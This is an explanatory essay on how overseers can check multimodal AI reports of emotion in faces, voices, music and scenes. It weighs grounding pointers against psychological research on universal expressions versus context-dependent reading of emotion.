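# Checking AI reports of emotion in faces, voices, music and scenes

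## What an emotion report claims, and what a crop or time span can show

Multimodal models are language models that take images, video or sound as input alongside text. People ask them to describe emotion, such as how the people in a photograph look, whether a caller sounds upset, or what mood a film scene or a piece of music has. The model's answer is an emotion report. Older software usually chose one label from a short list, such as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A language model can answer in free prose and give its reasons. The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this move from classifying emotion to explaining it. It also notes that general-purpose multimodal models, used without further training, often do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks.

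The overseer is the person or model that then has to decide whether to believe the report, often with only its text to go on. Many blind people are routinely in this position. *Innovation for Access* (2026), a survey report from the American Foundation for the Blind, found that 79% of its blind and low-vision participants used AI visual descriptions. Most used them to read text or describe photos, but some used them to identify the mood or emotions of people in photos. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) studied how 26 blind people check what such tools tell them. Errors can be hard to verify without sight, and the features that earlier researchers had designed to explain AI output also depended on vision.

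The overseer can also be a model. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) had pairs of models that could see an image argue about it before a text-only judge, which received their arguments and their descriptions of the image. In earlier debates over written stories, the debaters could quote the story, so the judge saw part of the evidence itself. Debaters have no equivalent way to show a text-only judge part of an image. A manager who reads model summaries of several hundred phone calls and has no time to play the recordings is in nearly the same position.

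### Why models point

A common remedy is to have the model give a pointer with its claim, called a grounding output. This can be a box around a face, a cropped image, or a start and end time in a recording. A box is usually a few numbers. In *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a training method for models that reason about images, the coordinates run from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the picture. *VG-CoT* (2026) instructs a model to cite coordinates for every deduction on the way to its answer, with the aim of making its reasoning trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues motivate grounding for emotion in particular by arguing that a bare label can leave users confused about how the model reached it, which raises doubts about reliability in fields such as healthcare and education.

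A pointer settles a claim if a person who saw only the boxed region could tell whether the claim is true. This test combines two requirements: *Faithful-MR1* asks for boxes around only the things someone would strictly need to verify the answer, and *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) has a model check whether the box holds all the evidence the answer needs.

A reader can check many claims by looking at the marked region. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) gives the example of a request for a box around a white, circular pill. The box instead surrounds a translucent capsule full of white particles, so anyone who can see the region can reject it. *DRAGON* (2026) applies the idea to diagrams, where the evidence may lie in several places and the model has to box all of them.

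*Faithful-MR1*, *VG-CoT* and *DRAGON* also all give the model the correct answer first, and the model then finds or cites the regions that justify it. The overseer of an emotion report, by contrast, has to judge whether the answer is correct, often when nobody has a verified answer to compare it with.

### One meeting, three pointers

Suppose a company records a meeting and asks a multimodal model to summarize it. The summary includes the sentence "the woman on the left looks anxious", with a box around her face in one frame. It also includes "his tone turns hostile at 02:14", with a time span from 02:14 to 02:19, and a statement that the sign by the door reads "306", with a box around the sign. The overseer has only the summary. A helper can open the two crops and play the five seconds of sound, but can't access the rest of the recording.

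The sign is easy to check. Unless the frame is blurred, the helper only has to read three digits, because nothing outside the box affects the answer.

In the crop of the woman's face, the helper can confirm that a face is there and that the brows are raised. (The overseer can check "on the left" without the helper, using the coordinates.) The crop can't establish that she is anxious, because people raise their brows when they are worried but also when they are surprised, interested or trying to read a badly lit slide. It doesn't show what a colleague has just said to her, what she is looking at, or how her face looks when she is at ease, and some people's brows are high even then. A second helper might look at the same crop and say "tired", and nothing in it would settle which helper was right. The first helper's "yes, anxious" is still some evidence, but only as a second opinion about the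 same face.

The time span also starts too late to check "turns", which compares the man's voice after 02:14 with his voice before it. A helper who hears only the five loud seconds from 02:14 cannot know whether the man has been loud since the meeting began. "Hostile" also implies that he is hostile to somebody, and he may have raised his voice only to be heard over the air conditioning.

### Five kinds of claim

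An emotion report such as "looks anxious" can be any of at least five kinds of claim, and different facts would make each kind true.

| Kind of claim | Example from the meeting | What would make it true | Does the box or time span contain that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical description | Her brows are raised | The position of her face | Yes; a claim about a change also needs the moments before it |
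| What observers perceive | People watching would call her anxious | The judgements of those people | No, only the thing they judge |
| What the person means to express | She wants the others to see that she is worried | Her intention | No |
| What the person feels | She is anxious | Her own state | No |
| The mood of a whole scene or piece of music | The meeting is tense | The effect of the whole on an audience, or what its makers intended | Rarely, since the whole is what counts |

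The Facial Action Coding System provides a technical vocabulary for describing faces physically. It catalogues visible facial muscle movements, called action units, and gives each a number. A lowered brow is action unit 4. A model that reports action unit 4 has described a face without using any emotion word, and a trained helper can check the description against the crop. Zhang and colleagues observe that boxes around people often lack the detail that emotion recognition needs, and that researchers have responded by adding action units and facial geometry to the model's input. These additions make the description of the face more detailed, but "anxious" is still as much an inference from the face as it was before.

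For voices, the corresponding term is prosody, which means how someone speaks the words, including pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* describes a set of recordings in which 24 professional actors spoke two bland sentences, one of them "Kids are talking by the door", in eight emotional tones. Because the words stay the same, any difference between the angry and calm versions of a sentence in an audio recording lies in the delivery. In the meeting, "his tone" refers to prosody, which an ordinary transcript leaves out.

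A pointer to a crop or time span can settle whether a physical description is correct. TechRepublic's *How AI Mirrors Are Changing the Way Blind People See Themselves*, relaying a BBC story, describes a blind man who used AI to choose photos for a dating app. The system described his expression as neutral when he was smiling. A sighted friend could have corrected the mistake by looking at the photo.

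Perceived emotion is what observers say the person, scene or music expresses. Claims about it are true or false of a particular group of people, so someone has to specify which group. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020) is the research closest to the imaginary meeting. The researchers filmed 32 students in 16 paired debates, each about ten minutes long, on whether South Korea's Jeju Island should accept Yemeni refugees. Afterwards each student watched the footage and rated their own emotions and their partner's for every five seconds. Five outsiders rated the same footage.

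Some of the ratings used two scales common in this field, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). *Bidirectional coupling of physiology and emotions reveals unique speaker–listener dynamics*, a later analysis of the same debates, describes both as running from 1 to 5. The anxious woman and the hostile man might both get a valence of 2 and an arousal of 4, and a reader given only those two numbers could not tell them apart. The raters in the debates also scored "nervous" and "angry" separately, from 1 to 4.

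Agreement between the three perspectives (the speaker, the partner and the outsiders) was generally low. Park and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It stayed low even after they adjusted the ratings to compare only changes from each rater's most common score, so that a rater who marks everything higher would not reduce agreement. They warn that people may suppress their expressions in a formal debate, and that agreement might be better in more natural conversation. A work meeting seems closer to the debate. If the overseer's helper agrees that the woman looks anxious, that is only one person's judgment, while the claim is about how judgments would be distributed across many people.

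A report may instead claim that a person means to express an emotion. The RAVDESS actor who says "Kids are talking by the door" angrily means to convey anger, but need not be angry with anyone. The woman in the meeting might put on a worried face so that the chair drops an agenda item. Her intention would make this kind of claim true, so she is the person to ask.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected social media posts that combined text with an image and asked the people who wrote them to label both the emotion they had felt at the time and the emotion they had expressed in the post. Three readers per post then tried to reconstruct those answers for 1,440 of the posts. Agreement was measured by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises missed labels as well as wrong ones. On the expressed emotion, readers matched each other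 at .57 and the author at .47. For joy the gap was wider, .82 against .58. Taking a majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the author only to .48. Posts are not faces or voices, so the figures may not carry over. But they show that observers can agree with one another more than with the person they are observing. An overseer who collects more opinions of the same crop may therefore learn a good deal about perceived emotion but not much about intention.

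Felt emotion is what the person in the image or recording is actually experiencing. (Some datasets use "felt" for the viewer's own reaction instead. In *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues (2025) showed people clips of actors and asked what each clip expressed and what they themselves "felt".) A region of a video frame can at best provide evidence of the woman's state of mind, and scientists dispute how good that evidence is. The obvious alternative is to ask her, but Park and colleagues point out that people conceal emotions, are not always aware of them, and can struggle to put them into words. They even suggest that there may be no ground truth for emotions at all.

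In the same debates, outsiders' ratings of arousal came closer to the speaker's own than the debating partner's did for 22 of the 32 students, even though the partner knew what had provoked each reaction. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the outsiders' rating was a majority vote of five people and the partner's came from one. The students also rated their own feelings while watching video of their own faces, which may have pushed their ratings towards an outsider's. Park and colleagues say the pattern needs further study.

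Mood is the hardest of the five to point at. "The meeting is tense" doesn't describe any single face, and the mood of a melancholy painting or an ominous piece of music isn't found in any single part either. A box around everything that makes a scene tense would often cover the whole frame, so it wouldn't show anyone where to look. A ten-second clip of music contains the notes, but it can leave out the earlier music that affects how a chord sounds.

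It is also unclear whether an emotion report about a song or scene describes what the audience recognises in it, what it makes them feel, or what its maker intended. *Happy Dance, Slow Clap* (2021) calls the first two perceived and induced emotion, a distinction it borrows from research on music and film. A listener can recognise a song as sad and still enjoy it. *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compared the emotion each film clip was meant to arouse with what viewers reported afterwards. Viewers felt the intended emotion about 97% of the time, but they also reported other emotions about 89% of the time, and in more than a fifth of cases another emotion was the strongest. The report "This is a sad scene" could therefore be right about the film-maker's intention but wrong about what a fair number of viewers mainly felt.

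### Four views and four questions

People disagree about what kind of claim an emotion word makes in these reports and how far to rely on it. Some treat expressions as readable signals of emotion, while others think expressions mean little without context. A third group takes emotion labels as descriptions of what observers perceive, and a fourth would bar emotion inference wherever it has consequences for the person concerned. They differ on four questions: how closely expressions track what people feel, whether a model bases its report on the evidence it cites, whether such a report can be broken into checkable claims, and what an overseer can test without seeing or hearing the input.

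## The view that expressions are readable signals of emotion

Many psychologists hold that when people are frightened, angry or delighted, their faces and voices change in regular ways that other people can read, even people from a distant culture. If they are right, the box around the woman's face in the meeting contains evidence of her anxiety, and the helper who opens it is reading a signal that evolved for others to read.

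Charles Darwin made the scientific case for this view in 1872. Ekman (1999) recounts in *Facial expressions* that Darwin had sent 16 questions about expression to correspondents in eight parts of the world. Darwin proposed, for instance, that people show astonishment with raised eyebrows and an open mouth.

His modern successors call their position basic emotion theory. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, describe emotions as brief, distinct states that help people deal with recurring problems such as danger, disease and the care of the young. An episode of emotion comes with a brief pattern of expressive behaviour, which observers recognise. The theory predicts that both the pattern and its recognition will be similar to some degree across cultures, and that other social mammals will behave similarly in comparable situations. Most of the famous experiments test whether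 observers recognise the patterns, and they provide much less evidence about whether the feeling produces the pattern.

### The matching experiment

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, and his colleagues found a way to measure how well people recognize emotions in faces. A researcher collects photographs of faces that show an emotion, usually posed. An observer looks at one photograph at a time and picks a word, such as happiness, fear, disgust, anger, surprise or sadness, from a short list in their own language. The researcher counts how many observers picked the expected word, then repeats the procedure in another country. If faces carried no information, observers with six words to choose from would pick the expected one about 17% of the time by chance. If each culture had its own expressions for emotions, observers would agree within a country and disagree between countries.

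Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the percentages that Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen published in 1969. The Fore live in New Guinea and the Sadong in Borneo.

| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
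| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | Top answer: sadness, 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | Top answer: anger, 56 | 52 |

In the United States, Brazil and Japan, a clear majority chose the expected word for every face. The Fore and the Sadong, who had seen far less foreign film and print, agreed nearly as well on the happy faces but much less on the rest. Most Fore observers who answered in Pidgin called the sad faces sad, but most who answered in Fore called them angry. The experiment probably measured, in part, how closely the emotion words in different languages matched.

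In 1971 Ekman and Friesen gave the Fore an easier task. A researcher told a short story and the listener picked the matching face from three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In the story for sadness, someone's child had died. In the one for fear, a person sat alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stood in the doorway. Adults picked the happy face 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the other faces shown, and the angry face 82% to 87%. Scores for fear varied more. Adults picked the frightened face 87% of the time when the other faces showed sadness and disgust, but only 28% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when they showed surprise and sadness. Children scored between 76% and 100%. According to Penn State, they seemed to do better than the adults, but they chose between two photographs, so they would have scored 50% by guessing.

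Ekman and a larger group then tested ten cultures in 1987, including Estonia and Sumatra. Observers saw three photographs for each of six emotions and labeled each photograph with one of seven words, the six emotions plus contempt. The lowest agreement was 60%, for disgust in Japan, and the highest was 98%, for happiness in Scotland. In a second round, observers rated how strongly each face showed each of the seven emotions. Every culture rated the expected emotion highest, so the agreement did not depend on forcing observers to choose a single word.

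### What the word list adds

It still depended on giving observers a list of words. An observer who thinks that a man in a photograph is listening hard has to choose the closest word on the list instead. Observers can also work by elimination. Penn State mentions that many students who try the task identify disgust first and contempt last. Happiness is also the only clearly pleasant word in Ekman's six, so someone who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would score 100% on happiness and about 20% on each of the others. If that person could also tell agitated faces from calm ones, the other scores would rise. The near-perfect figures for happiness are therefore weak evidence that people recognise happiness in particular.

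The 1971 stories didn't remove the problem, because four of the six contained the emotion word itself. For example, the listener heard that the person facing the pig was "very afraid".

Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren't As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* describes an experiment that directly tested the effect of emotion words. Researchers gave Americans and members of the Himba, a people of north-western Namibia, 36 photographs of six African Americans posing happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and a neutral face. Some participants heard the six category words before they sorted the photographs into piles, while others sorted freely. The Himba did not produce the expected piles without the words. Hearing the words brought both groups closer to the expected pattern, though the cultures still differed. Gendron and colleagues (2018), who review research in small-scale societies,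 suggest that people everywhere may sort faces by pleasantness but apply concepts such as fear as their own culture has taught them.

Defenders of the view reply with studies in which people answered in their own words. Carroll Izard ran experiments much like Ekman's at about the same time. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins was advising both men but told neither about the other, so their results were independent. According to Ekman (1993), Izard found that people across cultures still agreed on most emotions when they chose their own words.

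Haidt and Keltner (1999), in *Culture and Facial Expression*, tested the objection directly. They showed 14 facial expressions to 40 people in the United States and 40 in India and asked what had happened to make the person look like that. Participants could describe any event. Both the situations they described and the emotion words they used unprompted showed high recognition for most of the faces. The participants then did the ordinary word-list task with the same photographs, and the results agreed with their free answers. But Haidt and Keltner found no clear line between expressions that people recognise across cultures and expressions that they don't, and described a gradient instead.

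The reply defeats the claim that word lists create the agreement, because people without a list could not converge on similar answers if the faces gave them no information. It defends the published percentages less well. Someone has to score free answers, deciding for example whether "she has lost something" counts as sadness, and a generous scorer can reintroduce some of the inflation that removing the list eliminated. Free answers from India and the United States also can't show what happens in a society with little exposure to foreign media, and researchers have tested few such societies. Among the Himba, the words made a large difference. The published percentages are probably too high everywhere, and for isolated peoples the list may account for much of the agreement beyond the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

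### More emotions, with blends between them

Some of the view's defenders came to think that six emotions and posed photographs were too narrow a basis for it. The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy hold a version of the view that includes many more emotions, which shade into one another and are expressed through several channels at once. In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen recalls that he started as a sceptical data scientist and saw rival camps interpret the same results in opposite ways. He attributed this to the data, which he thought were too small and constrained to decide between the theories.

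Cowen and Keltner had 1,794 people judge 1,500 photographs of faces and bodies, using emotion categories, rating scales and their own words. They concluded that people can reliably tell apart at least 28 emotions. The categories organised the judgements better than valence and arousal did, which suggests that observers see more in a face than how pleasant and how agitated it is. But the boundaries between categories were not sharp. A face can fall between awe and surprise, and a report that gave it a single label would lose information.

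In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the approach in six countries. They asked 5,833 people to imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs and to rate, in their own language, how strongly each one conveyed 48 emotions and mental states. Using imitations helps separate the facial movements from the appearance and surroundings of the person in the original photograph. A neural network that predicted the ratings from the movements found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. The 48 terms are still a fixed list, though a much longer one than a list of six emotions. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, a company that builds software to measure expression.

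In this version, each emotion is a family of related states, and its expression varies accordingly. Keltner and Monroy describe an experiment in which students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States acted out their reactions to 22 imagined situations. The situation for awe was coming suddenly upon a huge waterfall. The researchers coded every movement and looked for those that at least half the participants made across the five cultures. For awe, these were raised eyebrows, a smile, an open mouth, a dropped jaw and a backward movement of the head. People from the five cultures shared 63% of the elements of the expression, and culture-specific habits accounted for another 14% of what a given person did. Indian participants, for instance, also puckered their lips. Keltner and Monroy acknowledge that participants only imagined the waterfall and that there is little evidence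 on spontaneous awe.

Other channels, such as body movement and touch, may convey emotion that the face doesn't show. In one study, people identified awe from whole-body movements two and a half times as often as they would have by guessing. People can convey gratitude or compassion, but not awe, by briefly touching a stranger's arm.

Some of the strongest recognition results come from vocal bursts, short wordless sounds such as sighs, groans and "woah". Keltner and Monroy report a study in which people in several cultures heard a brief story and chose the sound that fitted it from four options. They chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% expected by guessing. The four sounds were either all pleasant or all unpleasant, so listeners couldn't find the answer just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural decoding of positive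 and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, took the same precaution when they played sounds by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States to Swedish listeners.

Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping 24 Emotions Conveyed by Brief Human Vocalization*, collected judgements of 2,032 vocal bursts made in a laboratory and 48 from everyday life. Listeners distinguished at least 24 kinds of emotion, again with smooth transitions between them. For the everyday sounds, 88 adults judged clips from YouTube videos, including some of people watching magic tricks. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Cowen as saying that such sounds express inner feelings that are "difficult to fake". The experiment gives little support for that, because listeners also recognised the emotions in the laboratory sounds, which people had made on request. This suggests that such sounds are quite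 easy to fake competently.

### Six million videos

These studies concern what people recognise in an expression. Cowen and Keltner (2020) and colleagues at Google instead studied when expressions occur, in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains the method. Annotators watched video clips with one face highlighted and marked which of 28 kinds of expression appeared. They had no training or definitions, because the researchers wanted an ordinary person's impression. A neural network learned to predict these labels from the moving face, and the researchers kept the 16 expressions it predicted best.

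They ran the network on 3 million public videos filmed on mobile phones. Another network labelled the context, such as a wedding, a sporting event or a fireworks display. Expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos with fireworks, those associated with triumph were more common at sporting events, and those associated with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes. The context network used the images, so it might have labelled a video as a party because people in it were smiling, which could have made the result circular. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos and took the context only from titles and descriptions.

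To compare cultures, the researchers measured how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, then correlated these patterns between regions. The associations were 70% preserved, over videos from 144 countries, and neighbouring regions resembled each other more than distant ones. The annotators chose from a list of 28 categories, but the list can't explain this result, because nothing in it would lead them to label faces at Brazilian and Korean football matches alike.

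The 70% figure compares patterns between regions, so it doesn't mean that 70% of people at fireworks look awed. The pattern could be identical everywhere even if only one spectator in twenty did. In the University of California's announcement, Anwar wrote that the findings "confirm the universality of human emotional expression", which is too strong for a result that leaves up to 30% of the associations to vary. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* says the study does not address whether the expressions accurately signal what people feel. People who know a friend is filming them may also perform a little, and they choose which videos to post.

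### A code an overseer could use

If expressions were regular signals of emotion, someone checking an AI's emotion report could look up the expression in a table. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), which is critical of this view, includes the Facial Action Coding System chart that pairs each action unit with the muscles behind it. That chart covers only movements, and basic emotion theorists add a second table that matches combinations of movements to emotions. In Penn State's version, joy is action unit 6 (raised cheeks) with 12 (lip corners pulled up), and disgust is 9, 15 and 16. Contempt is 12 with 14 (a tightened lip corner) on one side of the face. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) count 26 studies with data on the contempt expression, most of them on this one-sided form.

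Suppose a report calls a man contemptuous and lists action units 12 and 14 on both sides of his face. An overseer who has never seen the photograph can object that the movements don't fit the word. If they do fit, a helper with the crop can check whether the man is making them. The woman in the meeting is a harder case. "Anxious" isn't one of the original six emotions, and the nearest is fear. The report would need to list more than her raised brows for an overseer using the code to favour fear over surprise or awe.

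The newer version of the theory makes the code more realistic but looser. A movement counts as part of the awe expression if half the participants made it, so an overseer can't reject "awed" just because the jaw hasn't dropped. The overseer may also need to know where the person comes from. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used software to measure 31 action units in 45,231 videos of people's reactions, and found that many movements accompanied similar experiences in Japan and the Western countries but differed in intensity. A slight movement on a Japanese face might therefore warrant the same entry as a broad one on a Canadian face.

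Checking the man's hostile tone would require a separate table for prosody. Such a table is conceivable, since Keltner and Monroy describe a study in which listeners in India and the United States identified 12 emotions from short samples of speech, each with its own acoustic features. A helper could then measure the pitch and loudness of the five seconds after 02:14 and compare them with the entry for anger. But this kind of code, for voices or faces, works only if the same signal means much the same thing regardless of context.

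## The view that expressions mean little without context

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks nobody can write such a code. People scowl when angry, but they also scowl when concentrating, and an angry person may frown, widen their eyes or even laugh. If she is right, an overseer can't look up what the woman's raised brows express, because that depends on what was going on in the meeting.

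### Emotions as varied populations

Barrett's constructionist account holds that the brain assembles each episode of emotion from more basic ingredients, as it does memories and perceptions, and has no dedicated mechanism for anger or fear. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, start from the difference between an instance and a category. An instance of anger is one event in one person's life. The category is a group of such events, and the dispute is over what they have in common. Apples share physical features, since they are roundish, fit in the hand and crunch. Foods are grouped by the use people have for them, so a grasshopper is food in some situations and a pest in others. On this account, anger and fear are more like food than like apples. Two instances of fear may share a goal, such as avoiding harm, while the faces, voices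 and heartbeats differ.

*The Context Principle* (2010) describes how rats respond to threat. They run away if the test chamber has a way out, and at other times they freeze or kick their bedding towards the threat. Their blood pressure rises if a researcher restrains them and falls if they are free to escape. Scientists call all these responses fear. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* found comparable variety in people. The researchers recorded bodily signals and collected reports of feeling when a participant's heart activity changed sharply without movement to explain it. A participant could show the same bodily pattern on occasions they described with different emotion words.

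Barrett (2017) calls this population thinking and traces it to Darwin, whom the opposing camp also cites in support. She suggests that Aristotle would look for one essential smile and treat the rest as errors, whereas the brain holds many kinds of smile and quickly narrows them to the one that best fits the context. Gendron and Barrett (2018) accordingly argue that observers infer emotion with the help of past experience, and can get it wrong. They reject the idea that people recognise disgust in a scrunched nose as they recognise a cup by its handle. Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, a notice about one of Barrett's later papers, quotes her as calling the meaning of any individual signal "entirely relational".

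The theory claims that people move their faces differently in different situations when they express the same emotion, and that observers rely on the situation when they read a face. An overseer can separate these two claims from the rest of the theory. Schools of psychology that don't share Barrett's ideas about the brain also predict the first claim. Evidence for both claims would therefore not prove that brains construct emotions, but it would be enough to make reports of emotion harder to check from a cropped image of a face.

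### What actors do with their faces

Most experiments on posed expressions leave little room for variety. The researcher gives untrained people a single stock situation, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", and they mostly pose a stereotypical expression. Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues (2021) found richer material for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* in two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors a character and a scene and photographed them playing it. One played a biker who comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

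The researchers used 604 photographs of 155 actors. First, 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. The researchers classified each scene by its highest-rated emotion, which put 128 scenes under anger and 94 under fear. Three trained coders listed the action units in every photograph, and the researchers compared each list with the one that basic emotion theorists predict for the scene's emotion. The match score is twice the number of action units the two lists share, divided by the combined length of the lists. If the theory predicts four action units and the actor makes two of them plus one other, the score is 4 divided by 7, or 0.57. Le Mau and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as strong support and 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

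No emotion reached 0.7. The median was 0.63 for awe (based on just two photographs), 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and below 0.4 for the others. The actors scowled in only about 30% of the angry scenes, and about half of their scowls were in scenes of other emotions.

Basic emotion theorists expect strong emotions to produce the clearest facial expressions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenes. The match scores did not improve, and the average share of predicted expressions that appeared in the wrong kind of scene rose from 58% to 77%. Intense scenes tended to evoke more emotions at once, which may explain part of the rise.

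Actors posing for a book of portraits have some reason to avoid obvious expressions, so the photographs may overstate how much ordinary people's expressions vary. Le Mau and colleagues suspect the opposite, that posing for a still photograph brings out stereotypes. The study can't establish what people's faces do when they aren't performing, because the actors were showing emotions on purpose.

In the second half of the study, another 842 people rated the faces alone, cropped to the head and neck, and 845 rated each face together with its scene. The ratings of face and scene together correlated at 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and at 0.66 with ratings of the face alone (both are medians, and 1 would be a perfect match). The scene had the larger effect for every emotion except anger. Some of the written scenes contained an emotion word such as "angry", the same flaw as in Ekman's stories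 for the Fore, and a written scene is more explicit than anything a camera records. But Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, came to a similar conclusion from six datasets. The situation alone predicted people's inferences as well as the face and situation together, and sometimes better, while the face alone was not enough.

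### The same face on a different body

In experiments published in 2008, Hillel Aviezer and colleagues combined the same photographs of disgusted faces with different bodies and props, which suggested disgust, anger, sadness or fear. One prop was a dirty nappy. Observers could look for as long as they liked. The review *Faces in Context* reports that identical faces conveyed strikingly different emotions depending on the body below them.

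According to *Asymmetries of Influence*, the angry context most strongly affected how people read a disgusted face, followed by the sad context and then the fearful one. This order follows how much a disgusted face physically resembles the typical angry, sad or fearful face. The surroundings could easily make a disgusted face look angry because the two expressions are already alike, but they less easily made it look afraid.

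*Asymmetries of Influence* also describes a test in which observers saw pictures of sad, angry and fearful faces for 600 milliseconds each, with body posture as the only context. The results did not fit the similarity rule well, so the rule may hold only for some faces or for richer contexts.

Words can have the same effect as bodies. *Context in Emotion Perception* (2011) cites an experiment in which observers were more likely to see fear in a scowling face after reading a description of danger. Observers also seem to add the missing emotion to the face itself. *Faces do not speak for themselves when it comes to emotion*, from the notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, mentions people who tried to copy the face in a picture and looked more distressed than the original. The same notes cite a 2012 paper by Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, whose title states that bodies, not faces, distinguish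 intense positive emotions from intense negative ones.

### Tracking someone who isn't visible

In *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*, Chen and Whitney (2019) took silent film clips of two characters interacting and blurred out one character's face and body in every frame. In one clip, a policeman talks to a driver, and viewers can see only the driver. While the clips played, 33 viewers moved a mouse around a grid of valence and arousal to show what they thought the hidden character was feeling. Another 32 did the same with the character visible.

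The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.76 for valence and 0.73 for arousal. Viewers might simply have rated the character they could see, assuming that people in a conversation feel much the same. When the researchers statistically removed the visible partner's ratings, a correlation of 0.35 remained, so the partner accounted for much of the result but not all of it.

New groups of viewers then watched other clips that showed everything, only the person or only the surroundings. The researchers used the partial views to predict viewers' ratings of the full clips. In the first set of clips, 58.3% of the variation that the predictions explained was available from either the person or the surroundings alone. *The Role of Visual Context in Emotion Recognition* (Chen, 2020) gives the shares that only one of the two could supply.

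| Clips | Only the surroundings | Only the face and body |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Hollywood clips | 14.6% | 20.5% |
| 9 clips of a person alone | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| 13 home videos and documentary clips | 23.2% | 17.8% |

The difference between the two shares was not statistically significant in any of the three sets. The second row matters because much of the "context" in the other clips was other people's faces, which a basic emotion theorist would count as more expressions. When nobody else was in view, the surroundings contributed about as much as they did in those clips.

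Chen and Whitney call context "necessary" as well as sufficient, meaning that the most accurate tracking requires it. Context alone or the face and body alone provided over half of the explained variation, so viewers usually managed fairly well with just one of them. In a follow-up, Chen asked viewers to choose emotion categories and found that context could override the category that the face and body suggested. *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* (Ortega, Chen and Whitney, 2023) used the category version to compare individuals and found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about autistic traits did worse on it. Two helpers with the same full recording might therefore differ in how much they can infer from it.

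### Does the face still carry a signal?

Basic emotion theorists can accept much of this evidence. They have never claimed that everyone makes the same face every time, and they attribute the variety to social rules about which emotions to show, deliberate self-control, cultural accents, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. On their account, the emotion still produces its expression, these influences then alter it, and context helps the observer adjust for them.

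Several results fit that reply. In Chen and Whitney's Hollywood clips, only the face and body could account for a fifth of the explained variation. The fearful context affected judgments of Aviezer's disgusted faces less than the angry context did, which could not have happened if the faces carried no information of their own. *Faces in Context* describes an experiment with faces blended in steps from happy to fearful, each shown on a happy or fearful body. The body had the most influence on the most ambiguous blends, which suggests that context matters less when the face is clear.

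*A hierarchical model of social perception* used a visual after-effect to find out when the body influences how people read a face. Looking at an angry face for a while changes how the next face looks, just as staring at a red patch makes a white wall look greenish. If an angry or disgusted body changed how the visual system processed the face above it, it should also change the after-effect. The body changed which emotion word observers chose, but the after-effect stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the brain first registers the face and combines it with the body later. Brain recordings complicate this, because an experiment in *Faces in Context* found a response to matching faces and bodies after only about 100 milliseconds. But an early response to a match doesn't show that the body changed how the brain processed the face, so the after-effects seem to me more direct evidence.

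Other results are harder for the defenders to explain. Adjusting for context doesn't explain why the predicted expressions became less specific in the actors' most intense scenes, where the signal should have been strongest. It also fits poorly with the finding that the scene alone predicts the final judgement better than the face does. The evidence rules out both the claim that a face means nothing by itself and the claim that an observer can confidently read most emotions from it. Barrett and her colleagues do not seek a compromise between the theories. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* rejects a proposal that basic emotion theory explains bodily states while constructionism explains the feelings that arise from them.

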